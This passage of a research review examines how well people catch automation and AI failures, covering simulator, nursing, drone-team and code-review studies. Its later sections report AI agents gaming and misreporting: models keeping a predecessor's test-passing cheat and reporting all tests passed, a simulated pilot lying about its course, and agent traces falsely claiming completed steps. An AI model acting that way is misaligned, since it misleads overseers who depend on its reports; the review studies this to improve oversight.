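The averages fit the claim, although the last three are modest and the individual studies disagreed. The trade-off looked sharper in six studies comparing automation that only assessed a situation with automation that also chose or carried out an action. The correlation in these studies was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. But only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is weak evidence on its own. If the sharper trade-off is real, it matters for AI agents, which routinely choose and carry out actions.

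These results are also only indirect evidence about missed failures. Performance "after it broke down" meant performance once the automation had stopped completely and people had to do its task by hand. They knew it had failed, so the measure shows how well they took over, not whether they would have noticed a silent failure. The situation awareness scores are more relevant, because in some studies they included errors of omission and commission.

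In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object to applying the result to professionals. Only four of the 18 studies recruited anyone other than students. One gave military personnel a task outside their expertise, and more automation made their routine performance worse. Another military study found no trend. In the third, airline pilots did better with more automation while it worked, but the study did not test them after it failed. Only the fourth, with air traffic controllers, tested people after a failure, and it found no effect on anything it measured.

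A small study can score zero even when a real effect exists, because the ranking method counts every difference that is not statistically significant as a tie. The four studies therefore do not settle whether more automation makes professionals worse at handling a failure, but they do not support that claim.

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that automation can be put on a single scale. They quote a report for the American aviation regulator about airlines that had defined fixed levels of automation for their pilots. Several of the airlines dropped the levels after using them, because pilots switch features such as the autopilot and the automatic throttle on and off in different combinations, which can't be ranked in a single order from least to most automated. An AI agent that may edit any file but has to ask before it sends an email is also hard to place on such a scale.

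#### The nuclear-plant study

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tests the claim on experts, using a study of licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. The crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of support from a computerised system. In the failure scenario, a valve did not close when it should have.

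The degree of automation did not significantly affect how well the crews dealt with the valve, and their situation awareness was better with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the study was not a proper test, mainly because the valve failed and the support system did not. More help from a working support system should make a fault easier to manage. A proper test would have made the support system fail, for instance by having it suggest a wrong step or not report the state of the valve.

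Wickens and colleagues also object to how Jamieson and Skraaning measured situation awareness. Operators had to say which readings mattered most at a given moment. They could do this well from general knowledge of the plant, for example by knowing that a valve's state was important without knowing whether it was open or closed. Operators did report feeling more out of the loop as automation increased, and Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning gave these self-ratings too little weight.

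They also object that the study had only eight crews in each arrangement of the conditions, which may have been too few to show a difference. The study did not measure routine performance either, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance when the automation fails. Endsley has since rejected the study's conclusion too, citing limitations in its method and conceptual errors.

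The objection about the valve is the most damaging, and an earlier table of preliminary results lends it some support. In that table, Jamieson and Skraaning put the operators' performance in the column for routine work and left the column for taking over from failed automation empty. Under their later classification, however, a valve that fails while the support system keeps running could count as a systemic failure, and therefore as an automation failure. The two sides disagree partly about the facts and partly about what counts as an automation failure.

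The study therefore doesn't refute the lumberjack effect, but Jamieson and Skraaning are right that nobody had shown it in professionals doing realistic work. Wickens and colleagues accept that whether it applies to such work is still an open question. To answer it, an experimenter would have to make the support system itself err without warning and compare how often experts noticed the errors at different degrees of automation.

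### Medical staff who receive wrong advice

In medicine, several experimenters have given professionals or trainees wrong advice. The person making the decision usually has all the evidence, such as an image or a patient's chart, and the AI adds an opinion, so a wrong opinion can do harm only if it changes a judgement the person could have made without it.

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), radiologists read mammograms with a decision-support system that sometimes gave wrong recommendations. These made radiologists at every level of experience significantly less accurate, and the less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the system.

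In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), researchers describe their larger study of 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed 10 past intensive care cases and rated their concern about the patient from 1 to 10. They did this with no AI, a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, notes marking the relevant readings on the patient's chart, or both.

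The researchers scored participants by how much more concern they showed for patients heading for an emergency than for other patients. Participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

A fall of more than 100% is possible because the score measures a gap between two ratings. Suppose that, without AI, nurses rate emergency patients 4 points higher on average than the others. An improvement of 53% to 67% would widen the gap to between 6.1 and 6.7 points. A fall of 96% would reduce it to 0.2, so nurses could hardly tell the two groups apart. A fall of 120% would make it −0.8, so they would be slightly more worried about the patients who were in no danger.

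This happened even on cases that participants found easy without help. The algorithm did poorly on some routine cases that nurses handled well on their own, but the nurses did not overrule it there and consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. A team whose members have complementary strengths should do better than either member alone, but only if the person can recognise when the AI is wrong. The researchers' later analyses suggest that the nurses could not do this reliably.

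Adding notes that explained the prediction made no significant difference. Without the prediction, good notes improved people's judgements and bad notes harmed them, as the predictions had, but the effect was weaker. A misleading note directs attention to the wrong reading, so it can lead a person to misread the evidence they would need to catch the error.

The researchers think the AI's prediction changed how participants assessed the patient. They don't believe participants were lazy or deliberately left the decision to the AI. Their explanation resembles the theory that an answer from a machine makes people give less weight to evidence against it. It is less consistent with Skitka's experiment, in which students who made more errors were more likely to say that the aid let them hand over responsibility. Both explanations could be true, since a percentage on a chart leaves the nurse to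 make the judgement, while Skitka's students received instructions on which button to press.

Average scores can hide this kind of harm. At the middle of each range, a good prediction improves performance by 60% and a misleading one reduces it by 108%. By this rough calculation, participants would do better on average with the AI as long as fewer than about 36% of its predictions were misleading. A hospital that tested only average performance could therefore buy a system that reversed its nurses' judgement on one patient in five. AI Frontiers recommends testing people and AI together and reporting results separately for cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly.

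The extreme figures come from the best and worst predictions, so they don't describe an ordinary shift. Almost all the participants were students, and a dozen nurses are too few to show how much experience helps. The researchers report that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from the AI's mistakes, which fits poorly with the finding that less experienced radiologists followed wrong advice more often. The difference may come from the tasks. Reading a mammogram is a specialised skill that improves over many years, whereas the misleading predictions in intensive care worsened judgements of cases that even students could assess.

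The AI in the nursing study supplied a number or marks on a chart. Language models in 2026 can also argue fluently for a wrong diagnosis and answer questions about it. The explanations could make the error more persuasive, or they could help a doctor catch it by providing more claims to check. Experiments in which the AI gives only percentages or labels can't show which effect is larger.

### Frequent failures and low stakes

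In nearly all these experiments, the machine fails much more often than a useful machine would at work. The aid in Skitka's experiment failed 12 times in about 67 minutes. If it had failed on one event in 1,000, a student would have worked for about 11 hours, on average, before it failed. Experimenters need frequent failures to get enough data from each person, but these failures also teach people that they can't leave the machine unmonitored.

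Detection rates from the laboratory may be too high for the workplace, where people may go for months without seeing an error. The research on rare targets suggests that they would then catch a smaller share of errors than the students did. The first failure is also likely to be the hardest to notice, and averaging over six or twelve failures gives it little weight.

They may also be too low, because mistakes had no serious consequences. Skitka's students took part for course credit, and missing a gauge could not cause a real crash. The patients in the nursing study had left intensive care long before anyone rated them. If people check more when an error would do more harm, as calculations of the value of checking imply, then a nurse with a real patient should check more carefully than a student with an old chart. Laboratory participants may also assume that the experimenter would not give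 them a badly flawed system.

These two distortions work in opposite directions, and none of the experiments shows which is larger. The 41% of unannounced events that Skitka's students missed therefore shouldn't be used as the miss rate for pilots or for people who review an AI agent's work. The comparison between groups is more trustworthy, because the students without the aid faced the same events and had just as little to lose. It shows that an aid can make people miss things they would otherwise have seen, but not how often this happens at work.

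Testing professionals in realistic simulators with rare failures would give better estimates, but getting a clear answer would take many more experts than most studies can recruit. Suppose that eight crews each face one failure, and that the true detection rate is 90% with one design and 60% with another. On average, about seven crews would notice the failure with the better design and about five with the worse one. A difference of two crews could easily arise by chance.

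## Simulated missions with an AI teammate that fails

In most of those experiments, a person monitored a machine or took its advice, but the machine did not depend on the person as an AI teammate does. An AI teammate's mistakes may start with a message that somebody sent late or worded badly, and its human teammates have to keep working with it while they decide whether it has gone wrong. Researchers at Arizona State University and Clemson University studied such teams in a simulator where three teammates fly a drone. They varied who or what the pilot was, and in their third experiment they deliberately made the pilot fail.

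### How the drone simulator works

The simulator imitates the ground control station of the Predator, a US Air Force drone. The team has to photograph ground targets, usually 11 to 13 in a 40-minute mission. The navigator has the map, plans the route and knows the speed and altitude limits at each point. The pilot controls the drone's heading, speed and altitude. The photographer sets the camera and judges each photograph by comparing it with examples of good ones.

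The teammates communicate only by text chat, and nobody can photograph a target alone. The navigator sends the pilot the limits for the next target. The photographer and the pilot agree on a speed and altitude that suit the camera. The photographer then takes the picture and tells the others whether it is good, so that the pilot can fly on. If someone forgets to send information, a teammate has to ask for it while the drone keeps moving.

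The researchers scored a team's efficiency at each target by starting from 1,000 points and subtracting one for every second the drone spent within range. They subtracted another 200 if the team missed the photograph or took a bad one. A team that spent 60 seconds in range would score 940 with a good photograph and 740 without one.

### A human pilot whom teammates believed to be an AI

*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019) summarises the three experiments, whose participants were all students. In the first, 20 teams of three flew five missions each, and every pilot was an ordinary participant. In ten of the teams, the experimenters told the navigator and the photographer that the pilot was an AI. The pilots didn't know about this.

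The teams that believed they had an AI pilot planned less and handled the targets less efficiently. They also gave the pilot more suggestions, liked the pilot more and found the work less demanding. Their good impression of the pilot was therefore a poor guide to the team's performance.

The researchers concluded that merely believing the pilot was not human made planning harder. But the groups also differed in whether they had met the pilot. In the ordinary teams, all three members saw each other when they signed their consent forms together, while the supposed AI had to stay out of sight, even during breaks. Meeting the pilot may itself have made planning easier. Separating the two effects would have required a third group that knew the pilot was human but never met them.

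The experimenters did not make the pilots fail, so this experiment doesn't show whether the belief makes people miss failures. Planning less could make people miss them, though, because a team that has agreed what the pilot will do next can more easily tell when the pilot does something else.

### A computer pilot with limited English

In the second experiment, ten teams had an actual AI pilot. Its developers built it with ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thinking. It could fly the drone and chat in restricted English, but an ambiguous message could confuse it and sometimes made it malfunction. Ten other teams had a randomly chosen participant as pilot, and another ten had a trained experimenter who followed a script for asking the right questions at the right time.

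Teams with the computer pilot performed as well overall as teams with a novice human pilot, and dealt with unexpected obstacles equally well. Both did worse than teams with the trained experimenter. At the targets, the trained experimenter's teams were the most efficient and the computer pilot's teams the least. The pilot's skill at coordinating therefore mattered more to overall performance than whether the pilot was human.

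Teams with the computer pilot asked for information more often than they volunteered it. The pilot could identify what information it needed but not what its teammates would soon need, and the people seem to have become equally poor at anticipating their teammates' needs. Lematta (2019), in *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming*, compares this with a hospital scheduling experiment by Chiou and Lee, in which people shared fewer resources with a computer agent that shared few with them.

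The researchers also argue that good teams communicate in a pattern that is neither too rigid nor too erratic. They measured how much of a team's message pattern repeated in sequence, from 0% for no repetition to 100% for perfect repetition. In three example teams, the one with the computer pilot scored 52%, the one with the novice 34% and the one with the trained experimenter 47%. The difference between 52% and 47% is small, and the computer pilot's team scored high partly because of periods when nobody wrote anything. Silence may mean that a team is struggling, but it isn't a rigid routine.

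### Ten missions with planned failures

The third experiment was a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person plays the part of the AI so that the experimenters can control its failures. Each team had two students, a navigator and a photographer, who believed the pilot was an AI. The pilot was actually an experimenter in another room who copied the computer pilot's limited vocabulary. The students had sheets of messages that the pilot would understand. Each team flew four missions in the first session and six in a second session one or two weeks later.

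Reports of this experiment give different sample sizes. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* reports 40 participants in 20 teams, while McNeese, Demir and colleagues report 44 participants in 22 teams in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*. The difference probably comes from exclusions. McNeese and colleagues left two teams out of their comparison of strong and weak teams because these two had performed well but overcome few failures. Lematta says one of the two was excluded for measurement error and the other for extremely low performance, and dropped a third team because some of its messages were missing. If McNeese and colleagues' reason is correct, the exclusions made performing well and overcoming failures look more closely linked than they were.

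The first mission had no failures. Each later mission had one display failure, which hid information from the photographer or the pilot, and one failure of the supposed AI. Grimm, Gorman and colleagues describe three types of each failure in *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, with failures lasting five to seven minutes. The last mission added a simulated cyberattack, after which the pilot gave false reports.

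| Failure | What went wrong | What the team had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Display, type I | The photographer lost sight of the target information | Get it from teammates |
| Display, type II | The pilot could not see altitude or airspeed | Send the pilot the figures |
| Display, type III | The pilot also lost the time, distance and bearing to the target | Send the pilot all of these |
| Agent, type I | The pilot kept asking for information it already had | Notice this and send the information again |
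| Agent, type II | The pilot left before the photographer could take the picture | Tell it to go back |
| Agent, type III | The pilot misunderstood the instructions for a target | Repeat them until it got the settings right |
| Cyberattack | The pilot flew towards enemy territory and denied it | Report this to an outside intelligence contact |

Teams overcame 65% of the display failures and 64% of the agent failures, but only 41% of teams overcame the cyberattack. As the missions went on, teams overcame more of the display failures and fewer of the agent failures. Since the two averages are almost equal, these opposite trends suggest that teams handled the agent failures better than the display failures at first and worse by the end.

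A team overcame a display or agent failure if it got a good photograph of the affected target in time, so these percentages don't measure how often people noticed failures. The other 36% of agent failures include some that people noticed but couldn't fix, since Cooke describes drone teams that knew something was wrong but gave up and flew on. To separate the failures people missed from those they gave up on, the researchers would have had to ask people during the mission what they thought the pilot was doing.

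#### Why the agent's failures may have become harder

In *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, Demir, McNeese and colleagues offer three possible reasons why teams coped less well with the agent's failures than with display failures. A display failure is obvious because someone loses information and asks for it, whereas people take longer to recognise the agent's odd behaviour as a failure. People may also trust the agent too much and themselves too little, and so let the failure continue.

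The first two reasons can explain why agent failures were hard, but not why teams got worse at handling them with practice. The order of the failures might explain that. Type III, which the researchers considered the most complex agent failure, came up only once in missions 2 to 7. It then came up in all of the last three missions in Grimm and colleagues' schedule, and in two of them in Lematta's. The hardest display failure was spread more evenly. Because the order was fixed, the experiment can't show whether teams got worse at handling agent failures or met harder ones later on. Giving different teams the failures in different orders would have separated these two explanations.

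Tiredness is a less likely explanation, because it should have made the display failures harder as well.

Grimm and colleagues also measured how much a team's activity changed during failures. They recorded the state of the chat, controls and aircraft every second, and calculated the entropy of these states over two-minute windows:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of the window spent in each state. A team that stayed in one state would score 0, and a team that divided its time equally among four states would score 2. Activity was more varied during display failures than in routine flight, and more varied still during agent failures. This doesn't prove that people noticed the failures, because a pilot that flies away early changes the state of the aircraft by itself.

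During agent failures, teams whose aircraft reached its most unusual pattern of activity sooner were also more efficient at the target. The correlation was −0.33, which accounts for about 11% of the variation in efficiency. It was the strongest of the 192 correlations the researchers calculated for this experiment, so it might well be weaker in another group of teams.

#### The pilot that gave false reports

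The cyberattack was the closest of these events to a silent failure. The pilot denied where the drone was going, but the navigator could see its position on a map. During training, the experimenters had also pointed out the forbidden location and told the navigator to raise the alarm if the drone flew towards it. The 41% success rate means that the navigator or photographer did so in 9 of the 22 teams.

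Teams may have failed for reasons other than believing the AI over the map. They had received that warning one or two weeks earlier, and the attack came near the end of a seven-hour session, in the busiest mission. They also had to contact someone outside the team, which no other failure required. A navigator might have noticed the wrong course but argued with the pilot instead of contacting that person. With only 22 teams and one attack each, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 61%, so it is also unclear whether most teams would fail.

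### What stronger teams did differently

*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* compares two teams in the final mission. Members of the stronger team wrote to each other more during every failure, and the team overcame all the failures, including the cyberattack. The weaker team also wrote more during the display failure and overcame it. But its navigator took no part in dealing with the agent's failure, and its photographer may not have noticed the cyberattack.

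The other teams showed a similar difference. The researchers sorted teams into three groups by mission score, efficiency at targets and number of failures overcome. Two experimenters then classified messages as either volunteering information, such as a status update or a plan, or asking for it.

| Messages per minute | Weak teams | Middle teams | Strong teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteering, no failure | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.18 |
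| Volunteering, display failure | 1.42 | 1.43 | 1.59 |
| Volunteering, agent failure | 1.50 | 1.57 | 2.04 |
| Asking, no failure | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Asking, display failure | 1.35 | 1.04 | 1.22 |
| Asking, agent failure | 1.39 | 1.26 | 1.63 |

Weak teams responded to agent failures and display failures in much the same way. Strong teams volunteered far more information when the agent failed than when a display did. They also asked for more, although the researchers had expected them to save time by asking for less. Strong and weak teams did not differ clearly in the total number of messages they sent, so strong teams were not simply more talkative.

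These rates don't show that volunteering information caused the success. Teams had to send information again to overcome two of the three agent failures, and the researchers had sorted the teams partly by how many failures they overcame. The counts also include the pilot's messages, and in one type of agent failure the pilot asked repeated questions.

Lematta instead counted messages whose content, sender or recipient was new to the team, excluding routine coordination. Strong teams averaged 46 such messages per mission, middle teams 22 and weak teams 36. Only the difference between strong and middle teams was statistically significant, and only by a lenient standard. Trying new ways of communicating may help, but weak teams also did this often.

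### Trust in the agent and in each other

McNeese and colleagues asked 25 questions about trust after the fourth mission and again after the tenth, with answers from 1 to 5. Average trust in the agent fell from 4.09 to 3.54. The evidence for this fall is borderline, since it is within the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance in the paper's text but at 5.1% in its table. But nothing suggests that trust rose, as it should have if people missed the agent's later failures because they had come to trust it too much. There is also no sign that trust changed differently in strong and weak teams.

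People trusted each other more than they trusted the agent. They were more willing to give a human teammate an important task they couldn't monitor (3.63, against 2.67 for the agent), and more eager to monitor the agent (4.18, against 3.30 for a human teammate). Strong and weak teams differed most clearly in the trust between the two people.

| Average agreement, from 1 to 5 | Weak teams | Middle teams | Strong teams |
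|---|---|---|---|
| I wish I could keep an eye on my human teammate | 4.00 | 3.40 | 2.50 |
| I would tell my human teammate about my mistakes | 3.50 | 4.30 | 4.33 |
| I would tell the agent about my mistakes | 3.31 | 4.35 | 3.79 |

McNeese and colleagues conclude that weak teams trusted the agent less than the others. This conclusion rests on just the last row, where only the difference between weak and middle teams was significant. With 25 questions, one or two such differences could easily arise by chance. Telling the agent about a mistake is also different from relying on its work.

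Members of strong teams came to find the pilot less like a real person and less enjoyable to work with. Perhaps they learned to judge it by what it could do instead of by what a human pilot would have understood. Judging it this way would help a team see that the pilot needed an instruction repeated, but Lematta's analysis had only five strong teams, too few to establish this.

McNeese and colleagues leave open whether low trust causes poor performance or the reverse. Teams that lost more photographs because of the agent had good reason to trust it less. But lower trust can also make people worse partners. In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023) had 54 people each move boxes out of a simulated house with a robot. For half of them, the robot began to fail in the second game. Those people then trusted and liked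 the robot less, and became less reliable partners to it.

Withdrawing from a robot that breaks boxes may be sensible, since a person can move the lighter ones alone. But in the drone simulator, nobody else could fly the aircraft, so the students had to engage more with the pilot when it failed. Falling trust might therefore explain better than excessive trust why the students overcame fewer of the pilot's failures over time. The researchers could test this by checking whether the students who lost the most trust were the first to stop repeating their instructions.

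### How far the drone results apply

The third experiment had no teams with an openly human pilot who made the same mistakes, so it can't show that people handle an AI's failures worse than a colleague's. In the second experiment, teams with the computer pilot overcame obstacles as well as teams with a novice human pilot, which gives no sign that people are especially bad at working with machines.

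Failures were unusually frequent (as in the earlier laboratory experiments), at roughly one target in seven, which may have kept the students alert. But the students were paid $10 an hour for a task they had just learned, and a professional crew would know more about how a competent pilot behaves. A follow-up experiment with 30 teams added more complex failures and compared kinds of training, but its participants also came from around the university and its pilot was again a hidden human.

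These gaps remain common. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 studies of people working with AI teammates, published from 2015 to 2025. They found that research had shifted since 2020 towards applied settings with higher stakes, but they still called for studies that follow teams over time and in their workplaces.

The pilot's failures are also dated. The pilot had a small vocabulary and misunderstood ordinary English, so its teammates could often trace a problem to a message it hadn't understood. A language model in 2026 rarely fails in that way. It can discuss a problem fluently, which its teammates may take as a sign that it will deal with the problem.

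### Language models that recognise a problem and leave it

In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on 240 tasks, such as refusing an unsafe shortcut, helping a struggling colleague and taking over someone's unfinished work. Each model worked with other language models and a scripted teammate that caused trouble, for example by hiding a result or pressing for a bad deal. No people took part as teammates.

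Each model first attempted every task alone with all the facts, and the researchers scored it only on the tasks it had solved alone. They also ran the tasks with a well-behaved scripted teammate. A failure in the test itself was therefore more likely to come from poor teamwork than from a lack of ability. Scores fell by 20 to 47 percentage points when the teammate caused trouble. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 82.2 out of 100 at its higher reasoning setting.

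In 45% of the 5,094 failed runs, the model had already recognised the problem. Among five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the figure was 62%. Wu and colleagues counted a problem as recognised if other language models, acting as judges, found that the model had named, questioned or objected to it in a message. The true shares may be higher, since a model can recognise a problem without mentioning it.

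That higher figure partly reflects where the leading models fail. They failed most often in negotiations, where they usually objected to a teammate's weaker offer and then accepted it. The deals they accepted still achieved 95% of the best possible joint score on average, so many of these failures were mild. In other tasks, the models mostly failed because they didn't notice the problem. When a colleague needed help that nobody had asked for, the model had recognised the need in only 12% of failures. In a closer study, three of the leading models stepped in on 92% of quiet days but only 72% of busy ones.

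In the tasks closest to checking a teammate's work, a model took over from a weaker one that had already cheated on a test, written a false record or gone along with misconduct. Leading models passed 97% of these tasks when they started from scratch but 81% when they inherited the bad work. They failed 56 of the 165 coding tasks they took over, and in 44 of those failures the final program still contained the cheat.

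In one case, the earlier model had added a line that returned a wrong answer so that the program would pass a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 described the test as a typo but kept the line and reported that all tests passed. A person who read only that final report would have had no reason to look further. GPT-6 Astra deleted the line and let the faulty test fail, which showed that something needed attention.

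Wu and colleagues then showed the new model exactly what its predecessor had changed. When the predecessor had edited a test, the edit remained in 1 of 18 runs, down from 17. But when the predecessor had written code to produce a particular wrong answer, that code remained in 16 of 24 runs, down from 22.

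## Experiments in which people review the work of AI agents

Unlike someone watching a gauge, a person reviewing a program or report by an AI agent often doesn't know where to look or what an error would look like. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so their style is little help in spotting errors. The reviewer didn't do the work and may not know which decisions went into it. An error may also be impossible to notice until the reviewer runs the right test or looks up the right fact.

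### Code that passed its checks

*Looks Fine to Me* began with interviews of 12 regular users of generative AI. They checked the AI's work less when little was at stake, when they were in a hurry, or when the system had been doing well. Some did this on purpose, while others realised it only when something went wrong. One, for example, discovered that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist. Some described long exchanges in which they approved actions or asked for fixes without thinking about what the AI had written.

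Memories can't show how often people miss errors, so the researchers then ran an experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent that edited the file directly. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, silently defective in two, and visibly broken in two, where a check failed and a comment explained why. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The program had to pass a set of hidden checks before they could hand it over, and the instructions explained that these checks covered only basic functions.

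Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The rate depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people who attended a second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's status | Kept the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
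| Build a waiting list | Kept the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up members' bills | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

People thinking about bills will probably think of refunds, but two classes that meet exactly at ten o'clock are easier to overlook. The 39% therefore applies only to these six defects, and a different six could have produced a very different figure.

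The researchers say that participants readily identified the visible failures, but give no rate. A rate would mean little, since nobody was supposed to hand over a program while its checks were failing. The researchers also don't report how often participants flagged correct code as defective, which is a more serious omission. Without this false-alarm rate, we can't tell whether the people who caught more defects were better at telling good code from bad or were just more suspicious of everything.

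Participants left most of the silent defects in place even though they handled only one program at a time. Competition between tasks, which seemed to matter in the flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, therefore can't explain much of this failure.

### Effective oversight and visible activity

Oversight is effective when the checking produces the evidence needed to reveal an error. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, participants did more than run the required checks, but much of this extra checking could not have exposed the defect.

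In the billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal this. The code handled cancelled charges correctly, so testing one would not reveal the defect either, though it looks like a more promising test because the task mentions cancellations. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose the defect, because the total should be zero. A participant could also find it by reading the code closely.

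The researchers combined participants' messages, test inputs and edits to trace how far each attempt got. Participants left 43 defects unfixed, which break down as follows.

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a real requirement, but not the one the code broke | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
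| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

If the last row counts as noticing, participants noticed 32 of the 71 defects (45%). Only five of the misses clearly fit the theory that people look at the evidence without taking it in. In 29 of the misses, participants never ran a test aimed at a particular requirement.

Silent defects complicate the earlier advice to measure complacency by counting people's checks. Counting works for a gauge, because every look can reveal a bad reading. But a silent defect is designed to pass the supplied example, so running the example ten times counts as ten checks and cannot reveal the defect. In the inequality for whether checking is worthwhile, *h* is then zero and the effort is wasted. A fair count would include only checks that could have exposed the error, and researchers can identify those only if they know what the error is.

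Some participants also handed the checking back to the agent, for instance by asking it to write the tests. This can work if the person understands what the tests cover. One participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, tried an input that did, and saw the code fail. Someone who only asks for tests and sees them pass may not realise that none of them covers mixed letters.

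### Confidence and effort

Participants were confident whether or not they had fixed the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed it and 4.12 when they hadn't. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. An employer who asked only the reviewers who were unsure to look again would have missed most of the programs that were still defective.

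Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 for the silent defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. The 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher for the one they caught. But participants gave these ratings after the task, so finding a bug may have made them feel more thorough.

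Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, but the longer time includes making the repair, so it doesn't show that a slower reviewer would have found more. They also spent 62% of the time without typing when they fixed the defect, compared with 43% when they didn't, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict who would catch a defect.

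### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

Participants seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. One success may have been enough to reassure them, as the theory of learned carelessness would predict.

The evidence for this is thin because only six people were in the group with a task in between, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Their counts are also slightly inconsistent, adding up to 13 defects when their overall rate of 40% after a visible failure implies 14 out of 35. One of their significance tests matches 13 of 24 for the first group, so that group's true rate was probably 54%.

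Participants also fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round, so on average seeing the visible failure made no difference. The comparison is weak because by the second round everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first.

Learning about their own mistakes may have helped more. After the first round, participants saw how their three programs had done, and in the second round they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but they tested a relevant requirement in 63% of tasks, up from 50%, and recognised the defect in 54%, up from 31%. One participant began to suspect that the tasks contained traps.

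Everyone received these results, so practice could also explain the improvement. The agent's first version was wrong in four of the six tasks, and these frequent failures may have kept people alert, as in the earlier laboratory experiments.

### Reviewing a record of the agent's steps

Many agents display a trace, a record of their plan, actions and reasons, because the finished result doesn't show how they produced it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether traces help people find errors in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser on a person's behalf and shows its steps as text and screenshots.

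In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with an agent. Together they got 1 of 9 pizza orders wrong, along with 5 of 10 lists of tuna recipes and 10 of 12 comparisons of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got to the right answer. Participants found the agent's trace long and repetitive. In the failed pizza order, the trace listed three items as added when only two were in the basket, and the participant believed it.

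The researchers then tried three shorter summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 with the linked text and 15 with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, so the checklist may have done better only because the errors in its tasks were easier to recognise.

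People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One said they could have followed a similar process, and another said they would double-check if the agent's path differed from their own. They were judging the agent by how a person would do the task. But an agent can follow a plan that a sensible person would choose and still misread a page or make up a price, so a familiar plan is weak evidence that the answer is right.

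For the final study, the researchers built a new interface around the checklist. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half of them with the ordinary trace and half with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
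|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, out of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong answers recognised, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Correct answers rejected, out of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Average time when recognising a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer, from 1 to 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 |

(The second and third rows follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.) The new interface did not change the detection rate, which was 54% with or without it. The two extra correct verdicts came from fewer false alarms. Participants recognised errors about 40 seconds faster, but with so few people this could easily be chance.

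Of these differences, only the rise in confidence when people accepted a wrong answer is statistically distinguishable from zero, and only barely. If the rise is real, it is a drawback of the new interface. With the ordinary trace, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the correct ones, so their confidence gave some indication of whether an answer was right. With the new interface, it no longer did. The researchers suspect that the green ticks caused this. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so participants saw one even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement.

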